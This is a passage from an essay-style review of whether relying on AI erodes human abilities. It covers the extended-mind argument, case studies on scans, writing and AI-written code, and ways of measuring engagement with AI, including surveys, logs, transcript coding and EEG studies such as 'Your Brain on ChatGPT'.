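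Defenders of AI can also point to what people do with the effort they save. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with its model Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Some took on work outside their specialism. One engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface and said he could not have done it on time by himself.

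Anthropic couldn't tell how its staff used the time they saved, though. heise online's *AI Use* describes another Anthropic investigation, which found that people mostly hand over complex tasks and keep the routine ones. People can put the effort they save into harder work, but in many jobs the harder work may be what they hand to AI.

### How a chatbot differs from a notebook

Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's notebook part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he wrote the information down because he had already accepted it. They consider the last feature debatable.

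A chatbot's answer usually lacks that last feature, because the answer is new to the user. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) calls this kind of joint work "midtended cognition" and places it between what people create intentionally and what an extended mind does.

Automatic acceptance is a bigger problem. It makes sense for Otto's own notes, but Shaw and Nave's participants did much the same when they followed about four in five of the wrong answers they consulted. By Clark and Chalmers's standard, a chatbot becomes more clearly part of someone's mind as they stop questioning it, so the extended-mind argument can't show that over-reliance is harmless. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a second Otto whose notebook has the wrong address. He goes to 51st Street and can't notice the mistake from the notebook alone.

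Someone therefore has to be able to judge what an AI produces. A security engineer in Anthropic's survey called a solution from Claude "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented but inexperienced colleague might suggest. A user without the engineer's experience might have accepted it.

But people can often check work they couldn't do themselves. A diner can tell that soup is too salty without knowing how to cook, and checking the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle takes only addition. The need to judge AI is therefore a reason to protect the abilities used in checking, which may be a small part of those needed to do the whole task.

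Another reason for children to learn things that AI can do is that some abilities depend on others. A pupil who lets a chatbot do her fractions will struggle in algebra, when she has to add fractions with letters in them. If she hands over the algebra too, she will be even less prepared for whatever comes next. An expert who delegates the same fractions already has the later abilities and knows what a good answer looks like, whereas the pupil can't tell which steps are safe to skip.

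Students can skip some steps and still learn what comes later. They once learned to multiply large numbers with tables of logarithms, but students who never use one can still learn calculus. To find out whether a particular step matters, researchers would have to compare how well pupils learn the next topic with and without it.

Help can also disappear, become expensive or become biased. If a whole profession relies on one AI service, an outage affects everyone at once. Brains fail too, as Clark and Chalmers point out, but usually one at a time, so a colleague can take over. A company whose staff can't work without the service would also struggle to refuse a price rise.

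As for bias, Otto controls what goes into his notebook, but a chatbot's developer can change how it answers. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If so, a developer that quietly changed a chatbot's answers about immigration would be tampering with its users' minds. People who accept the extended-mind argument should therefore worry more about who controls the tool.

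Finally, some thinking has value apart from its result. *Mindware* recalls the critic Neil Postman's warning about systems that do people's thinking for them, even in moral, social and political matters. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whom to support, and it names the candidate she would have chosen after a month of reading. Her vote is the same, but she can't defend it to a friend, and she won't know which news should change her mind. People have always borrowed opinions from parties, newspapers and relatives, but a chatbot makes it possible to get them all from one source.

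### Mental arithmetic

The calculator comparison works well for adults. An adult who can no longer do long division loses little, as long as she can still tell roughly how big an answer should be. She needs this check because people often mistype numbers, even though calculators rarely make mistakes. If a shop charges her £212 for three items at about £7 each, she needs to notice that the total should be near £21.

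The calculator argument is weaker for generative AI. A calculator takes over one narrow ability and leaves people able to judge the result, while a chatbot can take over the calculation, the choice of method and the check. The argument is weakest for children, who need some arithmetic to learn other maths.

### A doctor reading scans

Suppose relying on AI makes doctors worse at reading scans without it, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect happened with colonoscopy. A hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, and its AI is out of service for 2 percent of them. Compared with before the hospital had AI, its doctors find five more tumours per 1,000 scans when the AI is working and five fewer per 1,000 when it is not.

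- Extra tumours found with AI: 9,800 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 49
- Extra tumours missed without AI: 200 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 1

The doctors have lost some ability, but their patients are much better off. On these numbers, the risk of an outage would be a poor reason to avoid the AI.

The gain of 49 might not last, though. Part of it may come from doctors catching the AI's mistakes, and they may catch fewer as their skills fade. The AI could also become less accurate when the hospital buys a new scanner. The hospital could detect some of these problems by comparing the AI's readings with later biopsies, which doesn't require anyone to read a scan. But patients whose scans look clear rarely have biopsies, so the hospital might not learn of missed tumours for years. Some doctors therefore need to stay good at reading scans without the AI, but perhaps not all.

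### A pupil learning to write

Even if a chatbot could produce most of the texts pupils write, schools would still have a reason to teach writing, because it can be part of thinking. Clark and Chalmers give the example of a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes. A pupil who has a chatbot write his essay on whether zoos are cruel may never discover that his second reason contradicts his first.

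Here the extended-mind argument supports the concern about passive use, because the pen and paper extend the pupil's thinking through what he does with them. Drawing on work by Wilson and Clark, *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* makes the related point that external resources are valuable in large part because they contribute something different from what the brain does. A chatbot adds to the pupil's thinking when it objects to his argument, but replaces his thinking when it writes the argument for him.

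AI can therefore help pupils write without harming what they are there to learn. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* cites studies in which generative AI had small to medium benefits for higher-order thinking, by offering feedback and other points of view. It also cites evidence of shallower thinking among heavy users.

An experienced journalist risks less by letting AI draft than a nine-year-old who doesn't yet know how to write an essay. The students at Middlebury who let AI draft one essay wrote about as well as others a week later, probably because they already knew how to write one.

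### An engineer who reviews AI-written code

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its filing to go public that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing code line by line. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution or explain how much of Claude's code engineers change before it goes into use.

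Most programmers gave up writing machine code once compilers could produce it from more readable languages, and few ever check a compiler's output. But a compiler follows fixed rules to translate exact instructions. If an engineer asks Claude for a page where customers can reset their passwords, Claude has to decide many things she left out, such as how long the reset link should work, and someone has to judge whether those decisions were right.

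It's increasingly hard for people to do so by reading the code. According to the filing, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If rereading a day's code took ten minutes then, it would take seven and a half hours now. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps a complete mental model of its code.

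AI does some of the reviewing too. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which advertises an AI reviewer, states that the share of the company's code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after it introduced the tool. The tool may catch many bugs that a person skimming the code would miss, but its comments can be wrong, and two AI systems may overlook the same problem.

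Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes an amended filing in which Anthropic says it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude safely build successive generations of its most advanced models without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

Losing the ability to decide what a program should do and work out why it fails would harm the engineer. Forgetting the exact commands of a programming language probably wouldn't, because she could look them up or relearn them in an afternoon. Shen and Tamkin's AI users also fell furthest behind in finding errors. In the 2025 survey, some Anthropic staff feared losing the skills they need to write and criticise code. Nobody measured whether they had lost them, and people who review code all day may get better at reviewing it.

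That leaves open whether someone can become a good reviewer without first spending years writing code. Today's senior engineers did spend those years, so their success doesn't answer the question. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior staff make up a shrinking share of the company's technical hires, while its hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the same research, gives the junior share of technical hires as 27 percent in early 2025 and 9 percent in 2026, though the total number of technical jobs was still growing. A Deseret News article (2025) raises the concern that junior engineers will miss the apprenticeship they need for senior roles. If many companies hire this way and good reviewing depends on years of writing code, they could run short of people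 who can judge AI's work.

### A criterion for harmful loss

Losing an ability, or never gaining it, is a harm when something a person needs or values depends on having it, and they couldn't get it, or a good substitute, in time. An evaluator can apply this by asking four questions about each ability:

1. Does someone need it to catch AI errors that no other check would catch?
2. Does the person need it to learn something else that matters?
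3. If the help disappeared or became untrustworthy, would the damage be serious before people could relearn the ability or find someone else who had it?
4. Is doing it oneself part of the point?

If any answer is yes, the evaluation should test that ability without AI. If every answer is no, as with an accountant's ability to format references by hand, testing performance with AI is probably enough.

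The evaluator also has to decide who must keep the ability. A hospital may need only a few doctors who read scans well alone, but every child has to learn the arithmetic they will need for algebra. Even if a loss is a harm, that doesn't necessarily mean people should stop using the AI. The hospital that found 49 more tumours and missed one had a good reason to keep it, as long as it kept checking that the gain was real.

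### Where people will still disagree

People can accept this criterion and still disagree about which losses are harms, because they expect different things from AI. Someone who thinks AI will soon review code better than any engineer will see little reason to pay people to practise reviewing it. Someone less confident may want to pay for that practice as insurance. If AI turns out to be reliable, the practice will have wasted some time, but if it doesn't, a company that skipped the practice might need years to retrain people.

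The fourth question involves value judgments that no experiment can settle. One person may be glad never to write another condolence letter, while another thinks a letter from a chatbot isn't a condolence at all. Adults can mostly make such choices for themselves because they know roughly what they are giving up. A child who has never written anything difficult doesn't know this, so parents and teachers have to choose, and they will disagree about which abilities a child should learn before being allowed to neglect them.

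## Measuring engagement while people use AI

A school can test whether its pupils write well without AI. If they write badly, teachers can't tell from the scores whether the pupils let a chatbot write their earlier essays, missed lessons or never cared about the subject. To find out, someone has to look at what the pupils did when they could use the chatbot.

Process measures assess how engaged people are while they use AI, through questionnaires, activity logs or brain recordings. Researchers also need these measures to test the third premise in the argument for concern, that much AI use is passive.

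### Asking people about their own use

Many researchers measure engagement by asking users. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler and colleagues looked at ten recent papers on AI teaching systems that real students had tried. Nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own estimates of what they had learned.

Lee and colleagues (2025) instead asked people about their thinking, in a survey that collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information). According to Alam's (2026) summary in *PAUSE*, workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and participants' work shifted from solving problems towards checking the AI's output and fitting it into their tasks.

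Survey respondents who trust an AI more and examine its work less may be relying on it too much, or they may have good reason to trust it because they have seen it handle the task well many times. Their own descriptions can't establish whether the AI was right. Respondents also had to recall about three examples each, and some uses are easier to remember than others. Someone who asks a chatbot forty small questions a day is more likely to remember arguing with it about a budget than accepting an answer without a thought. The survey may therefore make people's use look more active than it is.

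Gerlich (2025) studied 666 people and found that those who used AI more tended to do worse on critical thinking, especially if they were young. Alam reports that cognitive offloading "mediated" this relationship. In a mediation analysis, researchers check whether two measures are still related once they allow for a third. If the relationship shrinks, the third measure may be the link between them. Here, that would mean AI use leads to offloading, which weakens critical thinking. But Gerlich's result is still a correlation, and the mediation analysis could look much the same if people who find critical thinking hard offload more and therefore use AI more.

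In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people one at a time, combining questions about their habits with seven short reasoning puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. Nine said they try to solve a hard problem before using AI, nine said they think briefly first, and only three said they ask AI immediately, though others may not have wanted to admit this to an interviewer. People who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience did worse on the puzzles, with a correlation of −0.36 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). In a group this small, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in ten.

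Dependence scales measure how people feel and cope without AI. Alam lists two recent ones. AIDep-22 includes a section on cognitive dependence, and SAID is for secondary-school students. Bari and colleagues describe related work on withdrawal-like discomfort and on preoccupation with AI. Such scales might identify people who would struggle if they lost access, but dependence is different from passive use. A blind lawyer who uses AI to describe documents might be very distressed to lose it and still question everything it tells her. A student who pastes in AI answers twice a term could get a low dependence score.

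### A self-check and its limits

Alam's PAUSE (Patterns of AI Use: Self-Examination) is a free website where people can examine how they use AI. It covers reasoning, creativity, learning and communication. In each area, users rate how often they do things like checking an AI's facts against another source, or turning to AI before thinking about a problem. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, with more points for more offloading, and the site converts the average to a score out of 100.

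The reasoning area also includes a small test in which users read a claim based on research and pick its main flaw from four options. They score 0 for picking the main flaw, 2 for a lesser one and 4 for deciding that the claim is sound.

In Alam's worked example, an invented freelance writer collects 20 points over seven reasoning items, for a reading of 71 (20 ÷ 28), which PAUSE calls a "moderate" offloading signal. On one multiple-choice question, the writer picks a lesser flaw in a claim. Finding the main flaw would have lowered the reading to 64, and accepting the claim would have raised it to 79, which PAUSE calls "strong". That one question can therefore move the reading by about 14 points. Alam acknowledges that people trained in statistics or experimental design will tend to get lower readings.

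Alam cautions that PAUSE doesn't measure the strength of a habit, a person's abilities or changes in the brain, and that a reading can't establish that AI caused anything. Alam offers no evidence of its reliability or validity. The questions can also make good use look bad, since someone who brings in AI early to challenge her plan will truthfully report that she turns to it early. And people whose critical thinking has declined may be less able to notice the decline.

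The website isn't always this cautious. Its demonstration of six months of results labels falling readings "improving", with a note that whatever the user changed seems to be working. A reading might equally fall because the user had nothing difficult to do for two weeks.

### What logs record

Logs can show how long someone worked before asking for help, what she asked, and what she did with the reply, without relying on her memory.

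The time before someone asks an AI for help can indicate whether they tried first, but it is hard to interpret for a single person. If a student opens a problem and sends her first message eight minutes later, she may have spent those minutes working on the problem or taking a break. She may also have thought about it on the bus that morning, which no log would record. Timing works better in large datasets with a good comparison, like the one Rismanchian and colleagues made between word problems and graphing problems, because breaks should affect both about equally.

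Researchers can also compare the AI's text with what the user submits, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measures based on this similarity. High similarity is good evidence that someone kept the AI's words, but weaker evidence about whose ideas they express. A pupil who works out her own case against zoos and has a chatbot tidy the sentences may hand in something very close to its output. If her classmate asks the chatbot for an argument and rewords every line, his essay will look more independent although he contributed none of the reasoning. Measuring copying has the same problem on a smaller scale, since people in the Trio trial who retyped code learned about as little as those who pasted it.

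Whether users check the AI's answers is especially hard to observe. Anthropic began its study of Claude conversations with a list of 24 behaviours it considers signs of skilled AI use, but only 11 of them can show up in a chat. Screen recordings would also show a user running a program outside the chat, but not checking a fact against what she already knows.

Padmakumar and colleagues take a more ambitious approach with their Offloading Score, which Alam describes. They use logs to reconstruct how a person would have done the task without AI, then estimate what fraction of the mental effort the AI took over. This comes close to what people want to know about passive use, but it depends on a hypothetical version of the work. Padmakumar and colleagues validated the score with 40 software developers on programming tasks, where the steps are probably easier to reconstruct than those of writing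 a poem.

### How researchers code transcripts

To turn conversations into numbers, researchers define several categories and assign each message or conversation to one. The categories may come from a theory, such as ICAP or Dewey's conditions for reflection, or from users' requests.

How a study defines engagement can build errors into its measurements. *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots* (2026) covers 3,297 dialogues and separates direct requests, which it treats as relatively low engagement, from exploratory inquiry. Direct requests include asking for a translation as well as pasting in the task and asking for the solution, so a student who asks for a translation while thinking hard about science in her second language could look passive.

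Some requests are ambiguous however carefully researchers define the categories. A student who asks how to calculate a standard deviation may want to learn the method or just to finish the worksheet. Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do I ...?* that procedural questions like this one are the most common type in students' conversations with chatbots.

Two people should code the same material separately to see whether the definitions work. Suppose each of them labels 10 of 100 messages as requests for the answer, and their labels match on 90 messages. That sounds impressive, but if they had handed out the labels at random, they would still have matched on about 82, because most messages aren't requests for the answer. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

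- Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The low figure is justified because the coders agreed on only five of the 15 messages that at least one of them marked as requests for the answer.

Large studies now use AI models to code messages because there are too many for people to read. Kobler and colleagues tested this on a score for how much students were exploring a subject as opposed to seeking solutions. GPT-5 matched the human score exactly 72 percent of the time when it scored one exchange at a time, but only 19 percent of the time when it scored whole conversations at once. The choice of unit matters a great deal because a conversation that opens with two thoughtful questions and ends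 with a demand for the answer has no single correct label.

The human coders, working on a smaller set of conversations, matched each other exactly 59 percent of the time. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58. If two experienced people often disagree about whether a student is exploring, a model that imitated one of them perfectly would still often disagree with the other. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) cites a warning from Misiejuk and colleagues that AI coding can be unreliable for subtle, context-dependent categories, and that researchers need to validate it again for each task.

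Coders can also agree perfectly while measuring something other than engagement. Kobler and colleagues calculate a conversational engagement score in which the number of turns counts for 40 percent and remarks like "I see" count for 15 percent. They based the weights on their own teaching experience because they had no data on learning to derive them from. The Trio participants who kept asking the AI to fix their errors would probably have scored well, although they learned the least.

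Another of their measures records how students respond to hints:

- Resistance to hints = (hints rejected + half of the hints ignored) ÷ all hints given

If a student gets ten hints, demands the answer after four of them and ignores another two, her score is (4 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.5. The score reflects how she responds to hints, which a count of her questions would not show. But she may have ignored the two hints because she had already worked out that step.

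### How often people ask for the answer

Kobler and colleagues applied their measures to 12,650 messages in 500 conversations from university courses and concluded that students mainly used the AI to extract answers. Use varied greatly with the setting. When the AI was optional, 59 percent of a semester's interactions took place in a single exam week, while students whose course included the AI often pasted in assignment questions word for word. With so few courses, differences in subject or tools could explain some of this variation.

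Other log studies found that outright requests for answers were rare. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), a large study of cybersecurity students with AI tutors, separately examined 6,036 conversations in which the student sent only one query. It found that 4.0 percent of these queries asked for the solution. Students more often asked the tutor to verify or fix something (27.9 percent) or to help them get unstuck (21.5 percent). Another 23.5 percent of the queries fell under "implement", and counting those as requests for the answer would raise the total to 27.5 percent.

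*Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) gives a figure of 7.0 percent, or about ten of 142 student messages, for a university assistant called PeteChat. The messages date from before its designers added rules against solving homework. In a further 13.4 percent of messages, students tested what the system would let them do.

Set beside the studies in earlier sections, these figures cover an enormous range.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
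|---|---|---|
| *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* | One-query conversations that asked for the solution | 4% |
| *Tutor, Not Solver* | Messages that asked directly for an answer | 7% |
| Maier and colleagues (fractions) | Practice problems on which people with a plain assistant asked for the full answer | 18% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Conversations classed as passive, leaving out those with only ready-made prompts | 37% |
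| Jin and colleagues | Exchanges that were passive in both the request and the use of the answer | 44% |
| Zahra | Messages classed as Passive Review | 46% |
| Liu and colleagues (second experiment) | People with AI who said they had mainly asked for answers | 61% |

Much of the range in these figures comes from what the researchers counted. If a student's only conversation consists of nine good questions followed by "just give me the answer", requests for the answer make up 10% of her messages but appear in 100% of her conversations, and a study that counts students might classify her as passive. The low figures also cover only outright requests, while the higher ones include people who accept an answer without asking for it so bluntly.

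Logs from one tool may not show what users do in another. A student who expects her course's AI tutor to give hints may ask it questions but get the solution from ChatGPT. The tutor's designers would then see only the more engaged part of her work.

The largest datasets leave it unclear how much people engage when they use AI. Anthropic found that in 85.7 percent of 9,830 conversations, people built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. But it included only conversations with several exchanges, which left out everyone who asked once and took the answer. Education Week (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 1.2 million student interactions by Securly, a company that sells monitoring software to schools. Securly flagged about one in five, but that figure combines cheating with signs of self-harm and bullying. Jeremy Roschelle raises the relevant question in the same article: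 what were students asking in the other 80 percent, and did it help them understand anything?

Even a perfect count of requests would not always show whether a student was learning or cheating. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* notes that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the context of each chat. Using AI to check practice exercises may be good self-study, while using it to complete graded homework may be cheating.

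The evidence therefore gives the third premise reasonable support for students, particularly when AI is built into graded work. Nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much AI use in general is passive. The habit of trying to get answers out of software predates chatbots. Kobler and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Aleven and colleagues in which 72 percent of help-seeking in an older kind of tutoring software was unproductive. Chatbots may have made this habit much more effective because, unlike the 2004 software, they can write an essay.

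### Recording people's brains

Brain recordings don't require people to type or report anything, so they might offer a way to measure silent thinking. The best-known attempt is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025).

In the study "Your Brain on ChatGPT", 54 people from a few neighbouring universities wrote short essays on prompts from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another 18 used a search engine, and the remaining 18, the "brain-only" group, used no tools. Each person attended three sessions in the same group, chose one of three topics each time, and answered questions about the essay afterwards.

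Participants wore an electroencephalography (EEG) headset while they wrote, which recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers calculated connectivity, a statistical measure of how strongly the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another, separately for the alpha, beta, theta and delta frequency bands.

Kosmyna and colleagues report that brain connectivity was strongest in the brain-only group, weaker in the search engine group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. People in the ChatGPT group also had more trouble quoting from essays they had finished minutes before, and felt the least ownership of them. The researchers describe that group's work by the third session as low in effort and mostly copied and pasted.

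Eighteen people came back for a fourth session and wrote about a topic they had chosen in an earlier one. Former ChatGPT users now wrote without tools, and people from the brain-only group used ChatGPT. The groups averaged nine people, so one or two unusual participants could change the results considerably.

The former ChatGPT users had weaker alpha and beta connectivity than the brain-only group had reached in its later sessions. The first-time ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than the regular ChatGPT users had shown, and they remembered their essays well. However, they were also trying a new tool on a familiar topic, and either could make the brain more active. Many readers have concluded that people should think first and use AI afterwards, which may be good advice, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

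### Cognitive debt

Kosmyna and colleagues call the harm they believe they found "cognitive debt". The phrase adapts a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for shipping software before it is ready, which saves time at first but causes trouble later. Similarly, a student who lets ChatGPT write her essay saves effort today but may struggle when she has to write alone.

Researchers have since used the phrase for different things. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) distinguishes two meanings. One is a decline in a person's engagement and skills. The other, Storey's, is a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of the software it maintains. A team could have a large debt of Storey's kind even if none of its programmers had lost any skill.

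Calling the effect a debt also implies that it causes harm later. Only the study's fourth session could show this, and the comparison is unfair. The former ChatGPT users were writing without tools for the first time in the study, while the brain-only group had done so three times by the end of its third session. The former ChatGPT users had higher connectivity than the brain-only group had in its first session. If ChatGPT had left them worse off, we would expect lower connectivity, although knowing the topic may have helped them. Human teachers and an AI judge also gave their essays high scores.

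### The criticisms

In *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praise the study for starting important research but list problems with almost every part of it. They calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is stricter than the usual 80 percent, but the study's 54 people are still few for the number of comparisons, and some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

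The analysis of the brain data involved up to 1,000 statistical tests. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, about 50 of 1,000 tests would look significant even if the groups didn't differ. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons where necessary, but Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell from the paper how the corrections were made or how the tests were chosen.

They also dispute the ordering of the groups. By one count of significant connections, the ChatGPT group was more engaged than the brain-only group in the beta band, and in some bands it had stronger connectivity than the search group. The quoting results don't fit the ordering either, since people who used a search engine quoted about as well as those with no tools. If relying on any tool built up a debt, the search group should have shown some.

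In the paper's results section, the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately in the fourth session, but in its discussion section, the people who had just switched to ChatGPT did. Until this contradiction is resolved, the quoting results from that session can't be used to support either side.

Quoting from one's own essay is a doubtful measure of learning. Someone who pasted in a sentence has little reason to know it by heart but may still understand the argument. Kosmyna and colleagues asked people about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but Stanković and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't report the answers. People who felt little ownership of their essays may simply have been reporting accurately that they hadn't written much of them.

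Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* covered scientists' warnings against reading too much into Kosmyna and colleagues' small experiment. Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, argues that the study's conclusions have conceptual as well as technical weaknesses. Kosmyna and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have repeated the brain recordings.

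Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) have tried to restrain coverage of their study. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, they ask people not to describe the findings with words such as "dumb", "harm", "damage" or "passivity". One version of the paper's abstract was less restrained, referring to "a likely decrease in learning skills", while the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* describes the study as preliminary and mentions only exploring "any potential changes".

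### Why lower connectivity isn't evidence of harm

A person who takes the lift uses her leg muscles less than one who takes the stairs. Sensors on her legs would show this difference, but not whether her legs had become weaker. Similarly, pasting in an essay is a different task from composing one, so people's brain activity would probably differ between the two even if pasting hadn't weakened their thinking.

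Low connectivity can also be a sign of skill, so it doesn't by itself show that someone is losing an ability. When connectivity fell in the third session among people using ChatGPT or the search engine, Kosmyna and colleagues attributed it to familiarity and called it consistent with "neural efficiency". Stanković and colleagues add that differences in connectivity may come from shifts of attention, a change of strategy or low motivation.

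In this study, a "significant connection" was one that was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections didn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall.

EEG could still be useful if researchers first established what it detects. They could record people reading an AI's essay closely and then skimming a similar one, and test whether the recordings alone are enough to tell the two apart. If so, researchers would have a way to detect silent questioning, which doesn't appear in chat logs or in Fan and colleagues' logs of clicks and keystrokes. To show harm, they would still have to find that people with low readings later did worse without AI.

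### What each measure can detect

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires about AI use | What people believe about their habits and effort | Forgotten requests, flattering answers, and whether AI caused a difference |
| Dependence scales | Distress or difficulty at the thought of losing AI | Careful users who need AI, and passive users who don't mind losing it |
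| PAUSE | Patterns in a person's own account of recent habits | Ability, lasting change, and early use of AI that helps thinking |
| Time before asking | Whether there was time to try first | What the person did with the time |
| Types of prompt | Outright requests for answers, and questions about reasons | Silent thinking, use of other tools, and what people do with the reply |
| Edits and similarity | How much of the AI's wording survives | Whose ideas they were, and whether the user understood them |
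| Checking in chats or screen recordings | Follow-up questions, tests and searches | Checks against memory, on paper or with a colleague |
| Quoting and ownership | Whether people remember the wording and feel they wrote it | Whether they understand the argument |
| EEG connectivity | Differences in brain activity during a task | Whether less activity means passivity, efficiency, low motivation or just a different task |

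## What a full evaluation would contain

A chat log can show that a student copied every answer, but someone has to test her later without AI to find out whether the copying harmed her. Schools and companies already collect grades, counts of finished work and satisfaction ratings, but all of these can rise even when people's abilities are getting worse.

### Why the usual figures can mislead

A homework grade now partly reflects what the student's AI can do. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) studied more than 500,000 grades from a large research university between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades in courses with a lot of writing or coding rose by 13 percentage points, or about 30 percent of its 2022 level. The rise was larger in courses where homework counted for more of the grade, which suggests that AI was doing some of the homework.

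Results can differ greatly when students work under supervision. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) describes a compulsory university course that replaced a take-home exam, in which students could use AI, with a supervised one. In 2025, 18.4 percent of students failed, compared with between 2 and 6 percent in each of the previous four years. The content, grading and examiner stayed the same, but other things changed, and a supervised exam may be harder even for students who never use AI.

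Counts of finished work are no better than grades, since a chatbot can complete a worksheet that the student never reads. Satisfaction can also mislead. UMass Amherst reports on an economics course in which one section of 29 students used AI with guidance and another section of 28 did not use it. The AI section was more engaged and more confident, but its exam scores were no better. In Shen and Tamkin's Trio trial, both groups reported enjoying the task, although the group without AI learned more. That group also rated its own learning higher, so self-rated learning gave some indication of the difference, while reported enjoyment did not.

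### What the proposed frameworks add

In *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) propose a broader evaluation that considers cognition, agency, emotional well-being and ethics together. This would include harms that exams don't detect. A student might keep her grades up but stop choosing her own essay topics, feel like a fraud, or avoid trying anything difficult because the software records every mistake. However, the paper synthesizes other people's research and offers no way to measure these effects.

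The same paper argues that these harms make each other worse, and the researchers developed that theory further in *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, August 2026). The later paper argues that people who hand their thinking to AI make less effort, come to trust AI too much and lose some control over their own learning. They then become anxious and less confident, which leads them to hand over more.

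The researchers compared the theory with essays by 49 students at three Swiss schools on the question "Does using AI change what it means to learn?" In 39 essays, students linked reliance on AI to reduced thinking. Far fewer wrote about emotions, and the researchers say the evidence is weak for the link that closes the cycle. Without that link, the harms wouldn't reinforce themselves. The essays also show only what students believe. To test the theory, researchers would have to follow people for months and see whether those who lose confidence then use AI more.

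*Framing, Judging, Steering* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) divides the ability to work with AI into three skills. Suppose a head teacher asks a student whether a new timetable has improved attendance. The student frames the task by deciding which weeks to compare and what would count as an improvement. She judges the AI's analysis when she notices that it has included a school holiday, and steers the AI by telling it exactly what to leave out. Her teacher couldn't tell from a single score for "using AI well" which of these skills she needs to practise.

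Their software gives students a vague problem, followed by an AI solution with two to four planted flaws, and scores each skill separately. So far, they have tested it only on 80 simulated learners. One AI model wrote answers for learners with strong or weak skills, and another graded the answers from 1 to 3. Strong framing skills raised the framing grade by 0.62 and hardly changed the other grades. Strong steering skills raised the steering grade by 0.43. The result for judging was guaranteed, because the researchers chose which flaws each simulated learner would find.

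The software can therefore distinguish skills that the researchers had already separated. Real students who judge well may nearly always steer well too. If so, three scores would add little. Apartsin and Aperstein have prepared a study to compare the grades with human experts' grades, but haven't yet reported any results.

They also argue that tests taken without AI measure a shrinking part of competent work. That may be true of many jobs, but they acknowledge that people can't recognise an error in a subject they don't know. A full evaluation would therefore measure both what people can do alone and how well they supervise an AI.

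Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, rank the claims that a study can support. The lowest level is evidence about an AI tutor's replies or components. The next levels are evidence that it teaches in a sensible way, that students do better on the task, that they learn, and finally that they remember the material later or can use it in a new setting. Of the 88 studies they examined, 76 reached at least the level of sensible teaching. Only ten measured human learning, and one reached the top level. Some of the others never set out to measure learning, but the argument for concern depends most on evidence from the highest levels, where there is the least.

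### A design that could separate the explanations

Suppose a university wants to know how chatbots affect students in an introductory statistics course. It could run a trial like this:

1. Everyone takes a pre-test without AI. It covers the statistics they are about to learn and some algebra they know from school.
2. The university randomly assigns each student to practise for four weeks with only a textbook, with a plain chatbot, or with a guarded tutor that gives hints but no full solutions.
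3. In the last practice session, the chatbot and the tutor give some wrong answers. The textbook group works on the same questions.
4. Two days later, students predict their score on a supervised test without AI and then take it. Some problems are of a familiar type, and others apply the same ideas in a new setting.
5. Students also try some word puzzles that have nothing to do with statistics. They can skip any they like.
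6. Three months later, everyone takes new versions of the statistics and algebra tests without AI. They then look for mistakes in an analysis that an AI has written.

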